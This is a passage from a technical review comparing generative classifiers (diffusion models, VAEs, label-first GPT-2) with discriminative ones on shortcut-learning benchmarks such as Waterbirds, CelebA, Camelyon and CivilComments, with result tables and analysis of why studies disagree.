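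On the image benchmarks, the discriminative models were tuned more than the diffusion models. They included ResNets of three sizes, with a search over training settings for each, while the diffusion models used the default settings for image generation.

In the table, "familiar" means data like the training data. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy on a new hospital's images for Camelyon, and accuracy on the worst region in later satellite images for FMoW. Class-balanced training is standard training that draws the same number of examples from each class.

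| Benchmark | Standard, familiar | Generative, familiar | Standard, shifted | Class-balanced, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

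The generative classifier had the highest accuracy on shifted data in every benchmark. Its lead over standard training ranged from 8 points on CivilComments to 47 on Waterbirds.

On CelebA, however, balancing the classes gave nearly the same gain with much less computation. The class-balanced network scored half a point lower than the generative classifier on the worst group and about three points higher on familiar data (94.1% vs. 91.2%). The generative result comes from a single training run, so the half-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was 3.3 points better than the class-balanced one on the worst group but 10.3 points worse overall.

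Li and colleagues also tried two methods designed for unknown shortcuts. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network and uses its mistakes to decide which examples the main network should focus on. On the worst group in Waterbirds, JTT reached only 32.9% accuracy and Learning from Failure only 28.9%. Both did worse than standard training on CelebA and Camelyon. Such methods may need group labels for tuning, which Li and colleagues withheld.

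### Robustness or better accuracy in general

A classifier that is better overall will usually be better on shifted data too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Li and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. Among discriminative models, the two accuracies tend to rise together along a line. A model above that line has effective robustness, meaning that it does better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict.

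On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same line as the discriminative ones, so their gains there could come from learning more from limited data rather than from resisting a shortcut. Standard training on Waterbirds scored 88.8% on familiar data, below the 95% achievable from the background alone, so those networks were doing badly in general. The generative classifier scored 96.8%, above that 95%, so it must have learned to use the bird as well.

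On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers were above the line. They may also have been above it on Camelyon, but the results there were noisy. So the clearest evidence of extra robustness comes from the two benchmarks where class balancing also helped most.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern on two more sets of photographs, Living-17 and Entity-30, in which the training and test images show different kinds of animal or object from the same broad classes. The effect was much stronger on Entity-30. They took the discriminative classifiers' results from an earlier paper, so this comparison is less controlled than the main one.

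### Model size

The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million. If larger networks are more robust whatever their training objective, the difference in size could explain the result.

Li and colleagues' best evidence against this comes from text. In their main comparison on CivilComments, the discriminative model had 67 million parameters and the generative model had 42 million. When they gave both models the same architecture and changed only the label's position, the generative model also had better worst-group accuracy.

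For images, enlarging the discriminative network from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 didn't help on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the step to ResNet-101 did. But a ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, and the diffusion model was still more than six times as large, so this test doesn't compare the two kinds of classifier at equal size.

Larger generative classifiers did better on both familiar and shifted data from FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon, a model 5.5 times as large did significantly worse on data from the new hospital, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

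Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs before fine-tuning it on CelebA helped, but the network still had lower effective robustness than the generative classifier trained from scratch.

### A partial replication

Sudakov and colleagues repeated three of the five benchmarks with the same selection rule. Their discriminative and generative models were all transformers of similar size, which removes much of the mismatch between ResNets and diffusion models. They also included σ-stitch, one of Puli and colleagues' margin-control losses, so their results give some evidence on whether changing the loss would be enough. Each cell in the table gives shifted accuracy for a smaller and then a larger model.

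| Method | CelebA | FMoW | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.2%, 35.9% | 13.7%, 14.0% | 58.1%, 53.8% |
| Class-balanced training | 42.6%, 45.3% | 13.9%, 13.0% | 57.8%, 54.3% |
| σ-stitch | 46.1%, 41.9% | not reported | 66.7%, 67.7% |
| Diffusion classifier | 60.1%, 59.6% | 28.1%, 27.4% | 58.6%, 52.5% |
| Autoregressive classifier, random orders | 60.0%, 63.9% | 27.6%, 27.3% | 78.3%, 76.3% |

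The diffusion classifiers kept their advantage on CelebA and FMoW. On FMoW, they were again far more accurate on familiar data too (57.1% vs. 31.0% for the smaller models), so that gain may reflect better learning in general. CelebA is stronger evidence, because standard training was more accurate there on familiar data. The σ-stitch loss closed less than half of the gap between standard training and the diffusion classifier.

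The discriminative transformers were weak, however. With class balancing, they reached at most 45.3% on CelebA's worst group, while Li and colleagues' class-balanced ResNet reached 68.9%, higher than any generative classifier in the replication. The choice of architecture can therefore matter as much as the choice between modeling p(y|x) and p(x|y).

The diffusion result on Camelyon did not replicate. Sudakov and colleagues' diffusion classifiers were at least 99.2% accurate on the training hospitals but no better than standard training on the new one, where Li and colleagues' model had scored 90.8%. The σ-stitch loss beat the diffusion classifier by 8 points for the smaller models and 15 for the larger ones. The two groups used different diffusion architectures and encoders. In both studies the larger diffusion model did worse on the new hospital, so overfitting may be part of the explanation.

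Sudakov and colleagues also tested models trained on ImageNet, using test images that differ from the training images in ways that don't involve one known shortcut. A diffusion classifier was less accurate than a supervised transformer of similar size on artistic renditions (39.3% vs. 40.9%), on photographs chosen for their difficulty (13.3% vs. 16.6%) and on images with added noise (46.7% vs. 62.0%). The advantage that diffusion classifiers had on CelebA didn't extend to these images.

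### Generative models that followed the shortcut

Three years before Li and colleagues' paper, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found in *Chroma-VAE* that generative training didn't prevent shortcut learning. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. The VAE's training loss is a bound on −log p(x). They attached a classifier to the latent vector and trained the whole network on both reconstruction and classification.

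The experiments used the same colored digits as earlier work by Pezeshki and colleagues. A digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time, while its color agrees 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the reversed test.

Suppose a classifier reads both features perfectly and, when they disagree, follows the color in a fraction f of cases (f is 1 for an exact model of the training data). Its accuracy is then

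training mix: 0.75 + 0.15f

reversed test: 0.75 − 0.65f

The table's last column shows a classifier's predicted accuracy on the reversed test, calculated from the value of f implied by its accuracy on the training mix. Yang and colleagues don't make this calculation.

| Classifier | Training mix | Reversed test | Predicted for reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative network | 87.8% | 17.8% | 19.5% |
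| VAE and classifier trained together | 89.0% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| VAE trained first, classifier added later | 89.7% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| Exact model of the training data | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The predictions are close. The two VAE classifiers did worse on the reversed test because they came closer to the best possible classifier for the training data. This supports the reliability condition from the analysis of exact models and refutes any claim that modeling the input is enough to prevent shortcut learning. But it can't show that generative training is especially prone to shortcut learning, since perfect discriminative training would have produced that same best possible classifier.

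These VAE classifiers also model p(x) and p(y|x), not p(x|y), so they resemble the transformer that read the comment first and predicted its label last. Yang and colleagues did test a class-conditional VAE, which is strictly a generative classifier, but on a different task, recognizing blond hair in CelebA portraits. The shortcut was a small blue square on 90% of the blond portraits and none of the others.

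| Classifier | Square on every blond portrait | No squares | Square on every other portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative network | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Class-conditional VAE | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Shortcut-free reference | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

The low scores in the last column are again mostly what an exact model would produce. Only blond portraits had the square in training, so an exact model would treat the square as proof of blond hair and misclassify every non-blond face that had one.

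The class-conditional VAE probably modeled the portraits poorly, judging by the other two columns. When every blond portrait had a square and no other portrait did, the square alone was enough for a perfect score, yet the VAE misclassified 6.5% of the images. Without squares, it did far worse than the discriminative network. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained diffusion model would behave.

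### Keeping the shortcut out of the classifier

Yang and colleagues' own method uses the same kind of model but keeps most of the information about the shortcut from reaching the final classifier. The method has three steps on the colored digits.

1. They divide a latent vector of 32 numbers into a part of 8 and a part of 24. The decoder uses all 32, but the classifier sees only the 8.
2. They train the whole network. The classification loss sends gradients only to the 8 numbers, which come to represent mainly the color. The decoder still needs the digit's shape, and most of that information ends up in the other 24.
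3. They freeze the encoder, discard the classifier and train a new one on the 24 numbers.

The new classifier scored 72.5% on the training mix and 72.4% on the reversed test, close to the 75% limit for a classifier that uses only shape. A classifier that used the 8 numbers scored 14.5% on the reversed test. When Yang and colleagues recolored the images, the 8 numbers changed more than the other 24. When they kept the 24 and replaced the 8 with random values, the decoder drew the right digit in either color.

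This is good evidence for steps 3 and 4 of the argument. Having to reconstruct the image made the model represent the digit, even though color was the better predictor. The result is also evidence against step 5, because a classifier with access to the whole latent vector still relied on color. The method even depends on the tendency behind gradient starvation, since it works only if the first classifier learns the shortcut and not the core feature.

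Part of the improvement may instead have come from the new classifier's tolerance of wrong labels, which made up a quarter of the training labels. The classifier was a nearest-neighbor method, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images, and voting averages out wrong labels. An ordinary network trained on black-and-white digits, which have no misleading color, reached only 65.6% on the reversed test.

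The method removes whichever predictive feature is easiest to compress, which may not be the shortcut. If the 8 numbers make up a larger share of the latent vector, they begin to represent shape as well, leaving less shape information for the second classifier.

Yang and colleagues also tested harder cases, including two in which the shortcut never failed in training:

| Task | Shortcut | Standard training, worst group | Their method, worst group |
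|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in CelebA | Gender | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Coat or dress, next to a digit | The digit | 0.6% | 73.8% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Source of the image | 10.3% | 57.8% |

The first two training sets contain no information about which feature will fail later, so the gains there depend on the shortcut being the simpler feature. The X-ray result is less impressive than it looks, because average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, not far above guessing. Yang and colleagues also warn that a whole background, as in Waterbirds, may contain too much information to isolate this way. The method therefore remains untested on Waterbirds, where Li and colleagues reported their largest gain.

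### Text classifiers with the opposite ranking

Kasa and colleagues tested classifiers on tables of numbers and on text, and concluded that generative classifiers can be more vulnerable to shortcuts than discriminative ones. In the tabular tests, the autoregressive network MADE did worse than an ordinary network of about the same size.

In those tests, MADE couldn't model the shortcut accurately because it predicts a single Gaussian for each feature. Within one class, the shortcut's values form two clusters, one for the 90% of examples where it is right and another for the 10% where it is wrong. LDA has the same limitation and still does well when the core feature is clean, so this may not be the only reason MADE did poorly. MADE also failed when Kasa and colleagues removed the shortcut from the test data, which should have left a well-fitted model with only the core feature to rely on.

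For text, they compared BERT, a discriminative transformer, with three classifiers that also learn to model the text:

- GPT-2 with the label first, which scores the text under each possible label and is a generative classifier;
- GPT-2 with the label last, which predicts the label after reading the text;
- a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and treats the label as one of them.

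The last two, which Kasa and colleagues call "pseudo-generative", train on the text as well as the label but output p(y|x) directly in a single pass.

In one experiment, Kasa and colleagues took SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative, and had a language model rewrite them as Gen Z slang or mock Shakespeare without changing the sentiment. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive excerpts were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean style. Trained on this set, label-first GPT-2 and BERT both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but worst-group accuracy was near zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT.

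A classifier that used only style would also score 90% overall and zero on the worst group, so GPT-2 seems to have relied almost entirely on style. Kasa and colleagues describe a test set with random styles, but the overall score must come from data with the same mix as the training set, because a model that got one of four equally large groups entirely wrong couldn't score above 75% on the test set they describe.

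The CivilComments experiment measured worst-group accuracy across eight identities that the comments mention:

| Model size | BERT | GPT-2, label first | GPT-2, label last | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3.3 million parameters) | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Medium (30.3 million) | 43.3% | 27.1% | 52.9% | 48.3% |
| Large (120.4 million) | 42.2% | 36.7% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Pretrained | 44.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% | 50.0% |

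The zeros in the first row are not clear evidence of shortcut learning, because a model that used no features at all could produce them. The small label-first model and the small masked model had identical results on all three reported measures, including an overall accuracy of 88.6%. If 88.6% of the comments are non-toxic, a model that always answers "non-toxic" would get exactly those scores and fail on every toxic comment.

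At the other three sizes, label-first GPT-2 still did worse than BERT and both pseudo-generative models. Kasa and colleagues' results reverse Li and colleagues' finding on label position. On the same dataset, Li and colleagues found 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with the label last, while Kasa and colleagues' large models scored 36.7% with the label first and 54.0% with it last.

The two groups chose their models using different scores, which may explain part of the reversal. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, in which toxic comments count for half the score. Kasa and colleagues used a score that weights each class by its frequency, so missing toxic comments lowers it much less. Their label-first models had overall accuracies of about 88% to 90%, compared with 79.8% for Li and colleagues'. The models may therefore have had different thresholds for calling a comment toxic.

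Thresholds can't explain everything, though. The two label-last models had almost the same overall accuracy (91.7% for Li and colleagues' and 92.1% for Kasa and colleagues' large one), but their worst-group accuracies were nearly 19 points apart. How each team trained and evaluated its models seems to matter about as much as the position of the label. Kasa and colleagues trained their text models with only one random seed, which adds to the uncertainty. They also acknowledge that BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, so the text experiments can't isolate the effect of the objective.

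### Whether reliability explains the disagreement

In several of the tests, the generative model followed whichever feature was the stronger evidence in the training data, as an exact model would:

| Test | Stronger evidence in training | What the generative model did |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | The bird, if clearly visible | Mostly followed the bird |
| CelebA hair color | The hair | Followed the hair more often than not |
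| Colored digits | The color | Followed the color |
| Blue square | The square | Followed the square |
| Rewritten film reviews | The sentiment, if clear | Followed the style |

The film review results don't fit the argument. Sentiment determines the label, and style points to the wrong label 10% of the time, so an exact model should follow the sentiment whenever it is clear. The model could be failing to do this because it counts the same stylistic evidence many times. A reviewer's opinion may depend on two or three words, while slang or mock Shakespeare affects nearly every word. If a model treated three stylistic words as independent evidence, each with odds of 9 to 1, the combined odds would be 729 to 1. Kasa and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could do so by measuring how much each successive word changes the model's odds for each label. In an exact model, style would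 stop adding evidence after the first few words.

Reliability also can't explain why two groups got opposite results on CivilComments, or why diffusion classifiers succeeded on Camelyon in one study and failed in another. How well each feature predicts the label depends on the training data, which were essentially the same, so the differences must come from the models, the training or the way the researchers chose and evaluated the models. Nor does reliability explain why a cleaner core feature made no difference to MADE.

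Varying the share of wrong labels in the colored digits, which Yang and colleagues kept at 25%, would test the argument directly. With 5% wrong labels, shape would agree with the label 95% of the time and color still 90%, so an exact model would follow shape and score 95% even on the reversed test. If reliability determines which feature a model follows, a well-trained class-conditional model should switch from color to shape as the share of wrong labels falls below 10%. Training a discriminative network on the same images would show whether cross-entropy delays or prevents that switch.
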